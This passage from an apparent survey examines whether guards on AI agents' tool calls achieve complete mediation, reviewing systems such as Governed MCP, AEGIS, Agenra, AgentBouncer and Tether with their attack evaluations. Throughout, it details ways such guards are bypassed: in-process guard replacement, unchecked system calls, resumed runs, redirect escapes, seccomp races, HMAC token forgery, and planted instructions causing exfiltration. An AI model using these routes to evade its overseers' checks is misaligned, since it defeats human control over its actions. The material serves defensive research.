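The six unchecked paths are system calls from ring 3, the processor mode in which ordinary programs run: `put`, `fetch`, `kv_set`, `kv_get`, `send_msg` and `recv_msg`. Their names suggest that they store and retrieve data and exchange messages, operations a guard is supposed to control. The developer plans to route them through the gateway at a later milestone, and until then limits the claim of complete mediation to the host functions and MCP tools.

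The original test could not have found these six system calls because it took its paths from the WebAssembly interface. Ring-3 system calls are a separate entry point, like the resume routine in the resumed-run example. A WebAssembly agent may be unable to make the six calls directly, but a native program could, including one that acts for an agent. *Elastic Gang* also mentions "agent syscalls", so agents may use interfaces other than host functions.

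The count fell from 123 to 59 even though the system had grown from 15 host functions to 18 in the meantime, evidently because the new harness counts in larger units. The revision also corrected other figures. The original version said the language-model check took 65 milliseconds, but that was the time to process one token. A complete check took between 332 and 556 milliseconds, depending on the model.

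### What the percentage is a percentage of

The new count can yield very different percentages. The revised system has 18 host functions and 20 MCP tools, and the developer reports that all pass through the gateway. If the harness counts each once, they account for 38 of the 43 mediated paths. The other 21 paths would then be five that pass through the gateway, ten that need no verdict and the six unchecked calls.

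| Which paths count | Mediated | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All paths in the harness | 43 | 59 | 73% |
| Only those that need a verdict | 43 | 49 | 88% |
| Host functions and MCP tools | 38 | 38 | 100% |
| All others that need a verdict | 5 | 11 | 45% |
| Those that need a verdict, with each mediated path split into eight | 344 | 350 | 98% |

The last row is hypothetical. It applies the original version's average of eight variations to the mediated paths and leaves the six unchecked calls as they are. The share rises from 88% to 98% without any change to the code. Testing the guarded functions more thoroughly would raise the percentage in the same way.

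The second row depends on a judgement about which paths need a verdict. A call that only gives up the processor, for instance, has nothing for a guard to check. But someone has to make that judgement for each call, much as the CQUAL team decided which kernel functions were "safe". Wrongly deciding that a call needs no verdict would leave an unguarded path out of the total.

A path inventory is more useful if the developer publishes the list itself. Let *U* be the set of listed paths that need a check and lack one, and *O* the set of such paths that the list omits. Complete mediation requires

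> *U* = ∅ and *O* = ∅.

The harness measures *U*, which contains six calls. Neither the harness nor any percentage calculated from the list can measure *O*. When the original version reported an empty *U*, *O* contained at least some of the six calls, unless the developer added all of them to the system later.

The developer ran the new harness during a single boot, so paths that appear only under another configuration or after a particular failure may be missing. The developer is also the only person who has worked on the system, including the kernel, the gateway and the harness. Someone who forgot an entry point when building the gateway could easily forget it again when listing the paths to test. An independent reviewer could reduce this risk by building a second list from the kernel's system-call table and comparing the two.

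### What the developer leaves unproved

The developer describes the argument as structural for the documented interface between agents and the system, rather than a formal proof about everything beneath it. It does not cover:

- flaws in the Anima OS kernel that an attacker could exploit;
- tampering with the hardware;
- information that leaks through timing or other side channels;
- errors inside WebAssembly code that return control to the host, which currently have no side effects there but would need another review if WebAssembly's rules for exceptions change;
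- a WebAssembly program that asks for a host function not on the list, which the system should refuse to load, provided the component that looks up the function reports an error.

The argument also depends on Cranelift, the compiler that turns WebAssembly into machine code. A bug in Cranelift could let sandboxed code read or write memory outside the sandbox, and that code would then no longer need a host function. Researchers found bugs of this kind between 2021 and 2023. The gateway uses a language model that the system loads from a drive without verifying a signature, so someone who replaces the model file can change the gateway's decisions without bypassing it.

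The result is also limited to Anima OS's own MCP server, because connections to outside servers over the web are still future work. Once such connections exist, the gateway will be able to check each request but not what the outside server does with it.

### Can a guard share a process with the agent?

Most guards for agents are libraries that run in the same process as the agent runtime. Governed MCP argues that such a guard cannot provide complete mediation. All the code in a process shares the same memory, and a Python program can replace its own functions while it runs. Code in the agent's process can therefore swap the guard for a function that approves everything, or call a tool without calling the guard. The paper demonstrates this with a ten-line script and concludes that the check belongs in the kernel, which the agent's code cannot modify.

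The demonstration assumes that the attacker can already run code inside the process. A language model cannot do this through its output alone, because the runtime treats its tool calls as data. Suppose an agent has one tool that reads a calendar and another that sends a message. Hostile text can make the model request the wrong message, but a request to either tool cannot replace a Python function unless a flaw in the tool lets its input run as code. For this agent, a guard in the same process can be as hard to bypass as one in the kernel.

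The reply fails once a tool can run arbitrary code, and it fails in different ways for different tools:

- If a tool executes Python inside the runtime's own process, the developer's argument applies in full.
- A shell tool usually starts a separate process, which cannot simply overwrite the runtime's memory. But it often runs under the same user account, so it may be able to edit the guard's code or settings before the next start. It can also write files and send data itself, without making another tool call.
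- A tool that only writes files can have a similar effect if the runtime later loads one of those files as a plugin or configuration.

Coding agents normally have a shell, so the developer's conclusion is sound for them unless a sandbox confines the commands. The conclusion is too strong for an agent with a few fixed tools. Verifying an in-process guard therefore requires showing that every path to a tool goes through the guard and that no tool can execute code with access to the guard.

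A programmer can also leave out an in-process guard without tampering with it, by not importing the library or by calling a tool's function directly, as `draft_reply` did in the workflow example. Harmless model output doesn't prevent either omission. A guard in the kernel has the advantage of covering programs whose authors forgot about it, but the six unchecked system calls are the same kind of omission at a lower level. Placing the gateway in the kernel protected it from tampering, but someone still had to connect each path to it.

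Vendors have taken different sides. Microsoft (2026) presents its Agent Governance Toolkit as adding policy checks and an audit log "in the same process" as the agent, and Governed MCP's developer names this toolkit as one that the script can bypass. Developers can also run the toolkit's policy engine as a sidecar, a second container next to the agent's, according to *Agent Governance Toolkit*, a post on a Microsoft blog (mosiddi, 2026).

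A sidecar protects the policy engine's memory and files from the agent, but it does not by itself protect the step where the agent's process requests a decision from the engine. If that step is ordinary code in the process, other code there can skip it and act directly, so something outside the process also has to block unapproved actions. NVIDIA's OpenShell runtime does both by keeping the policy engine in a separate process and running each agent in a sandbox that denies access by default.

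### Metis: one gate, five routes

A runtime can also send its tool calls through one checkpoint without a new operating system. *Metis* (Yu, 2026) describes a runtime in which built-in, plugin and MCP tools all go through one registry and one permission gate. The same gate receives approvals from a user at the screen, another program or a policy in an unattended session. A tool that runs a sequence of shell commands sends each command through the shell's permission check. A subagent receives a copy of the gate and a reduced list of tools.

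Metis also handles several tool calls in one response, the case in which a runtime might check only the first. If some calls in the batch need a person's approval, the runtime settles all of those questions before it starts any call:

> latest approval decision in the batch ≤ earliest start of an approved call

Yu tested whether the gate treated five routes alike: the built-in file writer, the shell, an alias (a second name for a tool), an MCP tool and an MCP tool loaded by a plugin. For each, Yu wrote one change that the policy should allow and one that it should deny. The gate returned the expected result in all ten cases.

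The test called only `CanUse`, the function that returns the decision, and executed none of the changes. It therefore shows that the gate gives consistent answers when called, but not that the runtime calls it before every execution or follows its decision. Yu describes the result as a check of declared cases and proposes a follow-up that would run the same change through each route in a sandbox, then compare the decision with what changed. That experiment would test mediation much more directly.

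A separate test did look at what happened after a decision. With the gate and the reduced tool list in place, a subagent could not carry out a forbidden action and saw none of five tools it could have used to escape its limits. With both protections removed, the action succeeded and all five tools were visible. The test had one case per condition, and Yu removed both protections together, so the result does not show how much the gate contributed.

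Yu states that coverage still depends on the path to an effect. The common gate intercepts the call to a tool but relies on the tool's description of what it does. If a tool registered as read-only also writes a file, the gate would apply the wrong check and let the call through.

The companion program that lets the agent control a desktop runs outside the main process and has a second gate. Before it sends a click or keystroke, it checks which application is in front and whether the agent may control it. By default it reuses the result for up to 250 milliseconds. If another window comes to the front during that time, the program can approve input for one application and deliver it to another, which is a check-then-use gap.

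### AEGIS: 48 attacks on the guarded path

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026), subtitled "No Tool Call Left Unchecked", describes a guard that attaches to an existing agent by modifying, at run time, the libraries the agent uses to communicate with a model. When a model's response contains a tool call, the modified library pauses the agent and sends the call to a separate server. The server extracts all the text in the arguments, checks it against 22 attack patterns and applies the developer's policies. It can allow the call, block it or hold it for a person to review. The software supports 14 agent frameworks in Python, JavaScript and Go.

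The team tested it on 48 attacks:

| Type of attack | Blocked |
|---|---|
| Database commands hidden in input | 11 of 11 |
| Instructions aimed at the model | 11 of 11 |
| Shell commands hidden in input | 8 of 8 |
| File paths that escape a permitted folder | 7 of 7 |
| Access to sensitive files | 6 of 6 |
| Harmful text buried deep in nested arguments | 3 of 3 |
| Sending data to an outside address | 2 of 2 |

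It also blocked six of 500 harmless calls, all of them legitimate database queries that contained the word "OR" in a condition.

The 48 attacks vary the content of a call but not its route to a tool, so they test only the guard's decisions. Yuan and colleagues' threat model excludes unguarded paths, including tool calls made outside the modified library. The evaluation therefore does not test everything the subtitle claims.

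AEGIS inspects the model's response, before the tool runs. If an attacker added a tool call to a saved run, the call would never appear in a model's response, so AEGIS would miss it unless the runtime separately submitted the restored call for checking. A route test would need to cover resumed runs, subagents and direct calls from the developer's code in each of the 14 frameworks, and to be repeated when a framework changes the functions that AEGIS modifies.

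A proof about the guard's decisions would not close this gap. The guard in *LEANGUARD* (2026) has machine-checked logic, but its guarantee still assumes that every consequential tool call reaches the monitor.

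## Machine-checked guards and the mediation they assume

A test covers only the cases someone tried, while a proof can cover every case. In 2026 several research groups published guards, or models of guards, with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which developers can also prove theorems about programs. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks every step of each proof. These proofs are strong evidence about the code they describe, but they usually cover only the guard's decision logic and assume that every tool call reaches the guard.

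### Agenra: one call through a verified core

*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes a guard for agents with a narrowly defined task. In its main example, an agent has to extract the public fields of a private report, look up Alice's address in a directory and email her the result once. A core compiled from Lean runs as a separate process and decides on each call. A Python program passes the agent's requests to the core and runs the tools.

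The agent refers to data by handles, which are names for stored results that cannot change. To send the email, it requests `Send(body=s, recipient=a)`, where `s` stands for the extracted fields and `a` for the address. The call then goes through these steps:

| Step | Where it happens | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The request arrives at the guard | Agent framework | Trusted |
| The program looks up the handles and forwards the call | Python | Trusted |
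| The core decodes the message | Lean | Trusted |
| The core checks the text's classification and origin, the recipient and the number of sends left | Lean | Proved, except for some basic tests |
| The core uses up the permission to send | Lean | Proved |
| The program calls the mail tool | Python | Trusted |
| The tool sends one message to Alice and does nothing else | Mail tool | Trusted |

A "trusted" step is one that the proofs assume is correct. An error in such a step can break the protection without making any theorem false.

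The handles close one kind of check-then-use gap. The core checks the stored text behind `s`, so the agent cannot describe the public summary and send the raw report. But the Python program must still call the mail tool with exactly the arguments the core checked. A bug there that swapped the two texts would send the private report even though the core had decided correctly.

The core uses up the permission before the tool starts and does not restore it if the tool fails, so a retry after a timeout cannot send a second email. The proofs cover one call at a time, so a lock in the Python program keeps calls from overlapping.

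Shivakumar and colleagues assume complete mediation: "All relevant sends, writes, delegations and protected responses pass through a modeled sink." A sink is a point where data leaves the task. In their list of claims, they give complete mediation as a remaining condition and state that no proof covers the whole integration.

They also describe several ways the assumption can fail. The Python program protects its handles from the agent's requests, but not from other Python code in the same process. An agent framework might log a rejection and run the tool anyway, as Cursor did when a hook denied a subagent. A developer might also omit some of a tool's effects when registering it. In one of the team's tests, the guard let a batch tool delete something because the tool's declaration didn't include that deletion.

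The team also tried the guard on real agents. Planted instructions made an unguarded Qwen model send the raw report in 15 of 20 runs. Agenra reduced that to zero, but so did an ordinary guard that the team had written by hand, so this test gives no reason to prefer the proved one. The first version of Agenra's policy lacked a rule about where the email's text had to come from, and when the team replayed calls captured from the agents, it allowed five that the handwritten guard refused. A proof that the core follows its policy could not have revealed this gap. The team added the missing rule after the replay.

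### What the other proofs cover

*LEANGUARD* verifies a program that evaluates policies about past events, such as "the customer has confirmed this exact exchange". It defines the meaning of these policies separately in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, and proves that the program agrees with the definition for every possible history. If a fact is missing or malformed, the guard denies the call. The facts come from the application's database through an adapter, so a model cannot gain approval by claiming that the customer agreed. The proof assumes that the adapter is correct.

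The team ran five Qwen models on simulated customer-service tasks. Without the guard, the models executed at least 33 calls that the Lean policy forbids, and with it they executed none. The guard enforces that same policy, so zero is the expected result. It confirms that the test program obeyed the guard's denials, but a call that bypassed the guard would probably not appear in the record the team examined. A language model that judged the same episodes against the full written policy flagged 5.6% of them with the guard on and 9.7% without it. Some of these flags may be the judge's mistakes, but the Lean policy also covers only part of the written one.

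On a second benchmark, which tests resistance to planted instructions, 13% of the calls the guard blocked were to tools whose effects it could not model, such as general shell commands. Blocking these tools is the safe choice, but it would make the guard hard to use with a coding agent, which depends on its shell.

In *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026) prove a theorem about a model of a guard and leave the implementation to others. Theguard is meant for agents that test a client's website for weaknesses. A contract lists the permitted targets and actions, a budget and the places where the agent may send its findings. One example allows at most 10,000 web requests, which must be GET or HEAD requests to the client's own domains.

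Let *P* be any finite sequence of actions that the agent attempts, and let Run(*P*) be the actions that remain after the monitor has denied those that break contract *C*. The theorem is:

> For every *P*, Run(*P*) satisfies *C*.

The result holds even if an attacker controls the language model. The proof goes through the sequence one action at a time. A denied action adds nothing to Run(*P*), and the monitor allows only actions that satisfy the contract. The result follows almost directly from the monitor's definition, and the hard part is making a real system match that definition.

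According to David and colleagues, mediation requires that every real effect produce a correct event, that every event reach the monitor before the effect happens, and that a denied effect not happen. The events must also list any disclosures the contract is supposed to control. David and colleagues call these requirements "deployment obligations, not mechanized lemmas".

In one of their examples, a page on the client's site redirects the agent to `admin.example-corp.com`, which is outside the contract. In the model, the request to the new address is a separate event, and the monitor denies it. But many web libraries follow redirects automatically. If the guard sits in a tool wrapper that receives only the first address, the second request goes out without producing an event. The theorem still holds for the recorded actions, but it doesn't cover that request.

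The Lean files also include a small model of a deployment that changes over time, for example when someone adds a tool. A deployment counts as safe if its mediation flag is on, and while the flag is on, only actions that pass the monitor can happen. The theorem shows that the contract continues to hold if no change turns the flag off. The model cannot establish whether the flag should be on for a real runtime.

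David and colleagues show that if tools can be arbitrary programs, no procedure can decide for every tool whether it will ever attempt a forbidden action. Inspecting each new tool in advance is therefore not enough in general, and they conclude that tools acquired at run time must stay inside a sandbox that preserves mediation.

### Isolation as an explicit condition

In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026), the agent must submit each tool call with a proof that the call keeps to an agreed contract. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is correct. In their example, a travel agency's agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10, and send the client's passport only to the consulate. If the agent tries to book an unrated hotel, no valid proof exists, so the Airlock does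 not run the call.

They prove that the client stays protected for as long as the contract runs, whatever the agent does, under seven assumptions. Three bear directly on mediation:

- **Coverage.** The mathematical model of a tool must include everything that can happen while the tool runs. If *E* is the set of states that the real tool can reach and *D* the set that its model allows, then *E* ⊆ *D* wherever the model applies.
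- **Execution integrity.** The Airlock must run the same tool with the same input that the proof was about.
- **Isolation.** The agent can affect the system only through calls that the Airlock runs.

Coverage is hard to establish without isolation. If the agent can delete messages directly while a tool is reading the mailbox, for example, the model of that tool has to include every change the agent could make during the read. If one of those changes would break the contract, the agent can never prove that any call is safe. With isolation, an engineer can verify each tool without the agent present, and Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the result carries over to every agent.

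The guarantee here still assumes that every call reaches the guard, but this assumption is specific enough to test. The usual way to satisfy it is to run the agent in a sandbox with no network route, except perhaps to the company that runs the model, and no access to the Airlock's files, memory or credentials. A tester can try each kind of access from inside the sandbox. The condition is also stricter than necessary, because an agent may keep direct access to a service if the tool models cover everything that access allows.

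### Making an unguarded call impossible to write

A developer can also design the executor so that it cannot run a call without evidence of approval. The `CheckedCall` type, an idea borrowed from CQUAL's checked objects, does this in a language with strict types. A short version in Rust looks like this:

```rust
mod gate {
    use super::{Output, Policy, ToolCall};
    pub struct CheckedCall { call: ToolCall }          // private field
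    pub fn check(call: ToolCall, p: &Policy) -> Option<CheckedCall> {
        if p.allows(&call) { Some(CheckedCall { call }) } else { None }
    }
    pub fn execute(c: CheckedCall) -> Output { run_tool(c.call) }
    fn run_tool(call: ToolCall) -> Output { todo!() }  // private
}
```

Code outside the module cannot build a `CheckedCall`, because the field is private, and it cannot call `run_tool` either. To run a tool through this module, it must pass the call to `check` and give the result to `execute`. The `CheckedCall` contains the call, so the executor runs the arguments that the guard examined. `execute` also consumes the `CheckedCall`, so the compiler rejects a second use of the same approval unless the type is copyable.

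The compiler enforces these rules on all code outside the module, without needing a call graph or a list of entry points. Indirect calls, which caused serious trouble for PeX and the Python tools, make no difference here because a function called through a registry still needs a `CheckedCall` to reach the executor.

A reviewer still has to read the module and look for exceptions. Rust's `unsafe` code can bypass the privacy rules. A developer could also create an exception by accident, by letting a standard library generate code that saves and loads `CheckedCall` values. A resume routine could then load a call from a file that an attacker had edited and treat it as approved.

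Python offers no such protection, since its private names are only a convention. Types also don't help when the guard and the executor are separate programs that exchange messages. The guard can then sign its approval, and the executor can verify the signature.

### Single-use signed tokens

Prifti, De Meo and Provetti (2026), in *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes*, use signed tokens in a system that manages coding agents. Before an agent starts a task, one or more validators, which are often language models, examine it. If they approve, the system issues a token with four parts:

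> token = ⟨identifier, task reference, validators' signatures, time⟩

The rule for starting a task requires a valid token that names that task. Each token works only once, and the agents do not have the signing key. The system leaves tokens out of saved sessions, so a task that resumes the next morning has to pass validation again. This closes the gap in the resumed-run example and also covers any policy change made overnight.

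Prifti and colleagues prove that a validation step precedes every execution of a task. They assume that agents cannot forge signatures, that agents can use only the tools the system exposes to them, and that every operation goes through the system's engine. A Lean proof covers the central part of the argument for a model with seven rules. Only one of those rules executes a task, and it requires a token, so the model cannot represent a task that starts any other way. The evidence for the real program is 17 tests, each run on up to 10,000 random inputs, which found no violation.

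The theorem guarantees that validation happens, but the validation may not check anything. For a study of bug fixing, the team configured the first validator to accept every task because the rules required one, and the theorem still applied to that configuration.

The same study shows why task benchmarks cannot determine whether a guard can be bypassed. On 191 tasks, agents fixed 60.7% of the bugs under the full system and 59.7% under a plain script that ran the same checks without tokens, a difference well within chance. The bug-fix rate does not measure how either system handles attempts to skip the checks, which is when tokens matter.

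### What still gets past a token

**Code outside `run_tool` can have the same effect.** In the Rust sketch, the types protect `run_tool`, but any other function in the program can open its own connection to the mail server. `draft_reply`, the workflow step that sent an email before its review, would still compile if it used an email library directly. One remedy is to give the mail password only to the executor. The Airlock similarly keeps custody of the client's passport and the agency's fee. Writing a local file needs no password, so the operating system has to restrict file writes.

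Prifti and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee fails if the signing key is compromised. Their implementation signs tokens with HMAC, which uses the same secret key to sign and verify. Any program that can verify a token can therefore forge one, so the executor needs as much protection as the guard. With public-key signatures, the executor would hold only a verification key, and only the guard could sign tokens.

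**The token may not cover the arguments.** As defined, the token identifies a task but does not include its contents. If someone edits the task's description after validation and keeps the reference, the token still matches. The implementation could prevent this by using a hash of the description as the reference. Agenra's optional approvals are stricter. Each applies to one operation with specific stored values, so an old approval fails if the agent edits the summary or even regenerates an identical one.

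**The token may cover too large a step.** The rule requires a token to start a task, but not for each file edit or test the coding agent then performs. Control over those calls depends on the second assumption, about which tools the agent can use. If the guard is to check every tool call, the executor has to require a token for each one.

### How much of complete mediation the proofs supply

The search that deletes the guard from a graph and looks for remaining paths treats the guard as a single node. Proofs like Agenra's help justify that simplification by showing that no route through the core's own code reaches "allow" without the required checks. This meets much of Anderson's requirement that the mechanism be verifiable. But the proofs provide no evidence about arrows that bypass the node, such as the one from the faulty resume routine to the executor.

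If the only goal is complete mediation, the token design is therefore the better use of effort. It turns a forgotten check into a compile error or a rejected request, though it doesn't prove that the policy is right. The two approaches can be combined by having a verified core issue the tokens.

Neither approach shows that the executor is the only way to cause an effect. Showing that requires searching the rest of the program for code that can send mail, write files or start processes, and confining whatever the search cannot rule out. For the trusted steps around the core, a tester has to make the guard deny each call and confirm that nothing happened, as with Governed MCP's gateway.

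## Checking below the runtime, at the operating system

Types and tokens protect the executor, but other code in the program can still write a file or open a connection without going through it. A check in the operating system can cover that code too. On Linux, a program needs a system call to open a file, start another program or use the network. A tool call's effects on the local machine therefore depend on system calls, whatever route the call takes through the runtime. In the resumed-run example, the waiting call skips the policy guard, but the executor still needs system calls to carry it out.

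The places to guard are therefore few, and the kernel's documentation already lists them, so nobody has to reconstruct them from registries and callbacks. The check also covers code that a tool starts. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a `git commit` inside a script that the agent wrote earlier. A guard on tool calls receives only the request to run the script, while the kernel handles every program that the script starts.

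### AgentBouncer: a decision on each system call

*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) describes a guard for coding agents that intercepts system calls while a tool runs. In the paper's main example, an attacker supplies a tool named `validate_patch`. The tool checks a patch, as described, and then silently deletes `/etc/gshadow`, a system file that holds password data for user groups. Nothing in the tool call reveals the deletion. AgentBouncer lets the tool run and denies only the deletion, and the agent still finishes its task.

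Each system call that touches files, programs, processes or the network goes through these steps:

1. A Linux feature named seccomp pauses the call and passes it to AgentBouncer, which runs outside the container where the tools run.
2. AgentBouncer reduces the call to an access request, consisting of an operation, a resource and, for files, whether the program wants to read or write.
3. It looks for an earlier decision on the same request in the same run.
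4. If there is none, it consults a preset profile of 60 patterns that it always allows, such as reading the system libraries in `/lib`.
5. If no pattern matches, it looks for an earlier approval that covers the whole directory.
6. If that fails too, a language model, the arbiter, decides.

The arbiter receives the user's task, the tool call, the agent's stated reason for the call and the access request. It denies anything unsafe. The less necessary any other request seems, the more certain the arbiter must be that it is safe. The kernel then either runs the system call or returns a permission error to the tool.

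Network traffic needs an extra step because a system call shows only an address and port, and the content is usually encrypted. AgentBouncer blocks direct connections to the outside and sends all traffic through a proxy. The proxy decrypts web requests and submits the full address and content to the same procedure.

An average task required 28,167 decisions. The profile covered 96.69% of them and stored decisions covered another 3.28%, leaving about eight for the arbiter. Without the profile and the stored decisions, the arbiter would have needed more than 25 hours per task.

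Joos and Pradel tested 85 harmful goals, such as stealing a file or overwriting credentials. They tried each one through instructions in the prompt, a malicious tool, a planted script and a poisoned code repository, for a total of 340 attacks. During each attack the agent was also working on a real bug-fixing task. They compared AgentBouncer with five other defences:

| Defence | What it checks | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks solved, no attack | Harmless tool calls it broke, no attack |
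|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 99.4% | 71.5% | None |
| LlamaGuard-Prompt | The first prompt | 84.1% | 75.3% | Not applicable |
| Drift | Tool calls, against a plan | 83.5% | 67.1% | 1.0% |
| AgentSentinel | System events, after they happen | 33.8% | 76.5% | 2.5% |
| AgentSpec | Tool calls, against fixed rules | 28.8% | 63.5% | 25.9% |
| LlamaGuard-Tool | Tool calls, with a classifier | 11.5% | 1.2% | 71.6% |
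| AgentBouncer | System calls, before they happen | 10.6% | 72.9% | 0.25% |

AgentBouncer stopped about 89% of the attacks with no measurable loss of useful work. It added 47 seconds to a task that took about a minute without it, and raised model costs by $0.0036, or 38%. It wrongly denied at least one system call in 3.4% of harmless tool calls, but most tools handled the error. For example, `ls` prints a user's ID number if it cannot look up the name.

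The interception caught most of the 36 successful attacks, but the arbiter wrongly allowed them, so they were not failures of complete mediation. The arbiter often allowed a program to read a sensitive file because reading it seemed harmless. It also allowed some writes to `.bashrc`, a file of commands that run when a shell starts, because it receives the file's name but not the text the program wants to write. Two attacks succeeded because of stored decisions. In one, the arbiter had approved reading a single file under `/sys` and extended the approval to the whole directory.

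Joos and Pradel also ran the system without the arbiter, denying everything outside the preset profile, and no attack succeeded. This suggests that every attack depended on at least one call that AgentBouncer intercepted, but the agent may simply never have reached some of the attacks. In attack-free runs with this setting, it solved only 8% of its tasks and often gave up early.

A monitor at this level can still miss some kinds of operation. AgentSentinel does not monitor the killing of unrelated background processes, and 16 of the 20 attacks that tried this succeeded. It also acts after the event, so in 24 attacks the damage was complete before it killed the process responsible.

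### Two decades of intercepted system calls

Researchers have intercepted system calls since the 1990s, and many of their tools had gaps. Garfinkel (2003), in *Traps and Pitfalls*, describes mistakes the developers made while building Janus, a sandbox that allowed or denied a program's system calls. Some of these mistakes involved indirect paths. A program that isn't allowed to open any file can still create one by crashing, if the kernel writes a core file. It can also receive an open file from another process. The kernel thus has second dispatch routes too, and whoever builds a check at this level has to know about them.

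Janus also kept its own record of what kind of network connection each descriptor number referred to. The developers had overlooked a system call that copies descriptors, so a program could make the record wrong and then use a connection the policy forbade. According to Garfinkel, experienced Unix programmers wrote this code and several other people read it, but nobody found the error until a rewrite years later. A short list of system calls is easier to review than an agent runtime, but each call can have side effects that reviewers miss.

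Four years later, Watson's *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* examined tools that run a check just before the kernel handles a call. These wrappers appear to meet Anderson's three criteria, since they run inside the kernel, intercept every call, and are fairly small. But the wrapper and the kernel each copy some of the arguments from the program's memory, and another part of the program can change them between the two copies, which creates a check-then-use gap. Watson found exploitable flaws in three such systems, and in one toolkit, 16 of 23 wrappers had at least one. The LSM hooks largely avoid the problem because they examine the kernel's own objects.

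The same gap can affect AgentBouncer's method. The Linux manual's *seccomp_unotify(2)* describes how seccomp hands a paused system call to another program, the supervisor, and states that the mechanism is "explicitly not intended as a method implementing security policy". If the supervisor tells the kernel to continue, the kernel reads arguments such as file names from the tool's memory again, and they may have changed. It is safer for the supervisor to open the file itself and pass the open file to the tool, so the tool gets the file the supervisor checked. Joos and Pradel do not list this race among the limitations they discuss, and the attacks they describe do not try to exploit it.

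The AgentBouncer paper does discuss a similar problem with stored decisions. If the arbiter approves running a script and an attacker then overwrites it, AgentBouncer allows the new version to run without another review. The damage is limited because the new script still needs approval for any new file or address it tries to use.

### What a system call leaves out

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a proposed specification for securing agents, ranks kernel checks as the hardest to bypass, but notes that they do not show operations such as "send email" or "query database". For example, when a customer-service agent requests a refund for order 4471, a guard at the dispatcher receives the tool's name and the order number, while a guard in the kernel receives a request to write bytes to an encrypted connection.

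A proxy like AgentBouncer's recovers part of this information by decrypting the request. The guard must also be able to parse the payment service's format to recognise a refund, and it needs the shop's records to decide whether the customer is entitled to one. If the connection uses a non-web protocol, AgentBouncer's arbiter may receive only the destination.

Tools that run on a provider's servers make no system calls on the developer's machine. The local kernel handles only the connection to the provider, which has to stay open for the agent to work. AgentBouncer also monitors only the container where the tools run, and the agent program runs outside it. AgentBouncer would therefore not monitor the `draft_reply` step, which sends an email from inside the workflow program, unless the developer put that program under the same control.

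*AARM* concludes that kernel checks should back up a guard that understands the requests. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) describes a design that keeps the guard at the tool level, where it can examine the order number, and uses the operating system to prevent tool processes from connecting to anything except the machine that runs the guard. A program that skips the guard then has no network route to the payment service. The restriction is simple enough for a tester to try each kind of connection from inside a tool process. It does not cover local files, which need a separate restriction.

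### Tether: stating a policy for a shell

Policies are hard to write for a shell tool even when the guard receives the whole command. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, illustrate this with three commands:

1. Upload `scratch/report.txt` to an outside website.
2. Copy `data/servers.csv`, which is sensitive, to `scratch/report.txt`.
3. Upload `scratch/report.txt` to the same website again.

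The first and third commands are identical, but the policy should allow the first and deny the third. A rule that evaluates each command separately cannot treat them differently.

Tether runs each command on a temporary layer over the file system, so that its changes do not yet affect the real files. It traces the system calls and holds outgoing web requests at a proxy. It then translates the calls into 11 kinds of abstract action, such as reading, copying and uploading. Every file carries a label, and copying a file passes its label on. In the example:

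- Before the copy, label(`report.txt`) = Public.
- After the copy, label(`report.txt`) = label(`servers.csv`) = Sensitive.

The policy allows uploads to this site only for files labelled Public, so it blocks the third command. Tether makes a command's changes permanent only if the policy allows every action the command takes.

System calls show that a program read one file and wrote another, but not whether the data in the second came from the first. Tether assumes it did, which avoids missed flows but causes false alarms. For example, if an agent searches the whole disk with `grep -r`, the command reads every file, including secret ones. Tether then treats the agent as having received the secret data and blocks later actions.

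Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks of coding agents. Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope but also stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless runs, or 4.7%. Seventeen of the 74 false alarms involved reads like the `grep` search. Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews commands, caught 91.6% of the same attacks but also stopped 9.7% of the harmless runs.

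The 100% applies only to runs within Tether's scope. The team left out runs with background processes or database operations, whose effects Tether does not yet model, although it can block such operations outright. They also estimate that 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other require someone to judge content, such as a harmful change to a file that the agent is allowed to edit. Rules about files and connections cannot catch such harm. The policy had 24 rules plus lists of exceptions, and the team refined it on benchmark runs, so it may raise more false alarms on unfamiliar work.

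Proofs in Lean show that the policy has seven safety properties for every sequence of abstract actions. The proofs assume that Tether translates system calls correctly. To test this, the team had another agent try to bypass the monitor. The agent succeeded in 40% of attempts against an early version, partly because Tether did not track hard links, which give one file several names. After two rounds of fixes, no attempts succeeded. Tether also has to block some newer Linux interfaces that move data without the ordinary read and write calls.

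Developers rarely write their rules in a form that a kernel could enforce. Zheng and colleagues studied the instruction files for coding agents in 64 popular software projects. Of the 1,127 policies about observable actions, only 26.4% included everything needed to enforce them. For example, "run the full test suite before committing" does not specify which command runs the tests. The ActPlane system has the agent write the concrete rule after reading the project, while the kernel prevents the agent from weakening rules loaded earlier. ActPlane slowed agent tasks by 1.9%, but it checks only events that reach one of its hooks.

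### A guard, a sandbox and an independent observer

In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) combined a guard on tool calls with a sandbox and measured the effects separately from both. The sandbox had no network access and made protected files read-only. Some tasks required an upload, so a third program outside the sandbox, the mediator, sent any web request the guard approved.

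The observer ignored the logs of all three. It ran two local web servers that kept a copy of what they received, and planted a new secret in each run. It also compared a hash, a short fingerprint of a file's contents, for each file before and after the run. Singh and Srinivasa counted a run as harmful if the secret reached either server, if the agent contacted the unauthorized server, or if it added or changed a protected file. They ran a pilot of 110 runs and a larger set of 300:

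| Configuration | Harmful attack runs, pilot | Harmless tasks completed, pilot | Harmful attack runs, larger set | Harmless tasks completed, larger set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither guard nor sandbox | 7 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 12 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Guard only | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Sandbox only | 0 of 14 | 6 of 8 | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
| Both, with mediator | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
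| Both, with mediator and text check | 0 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 2 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

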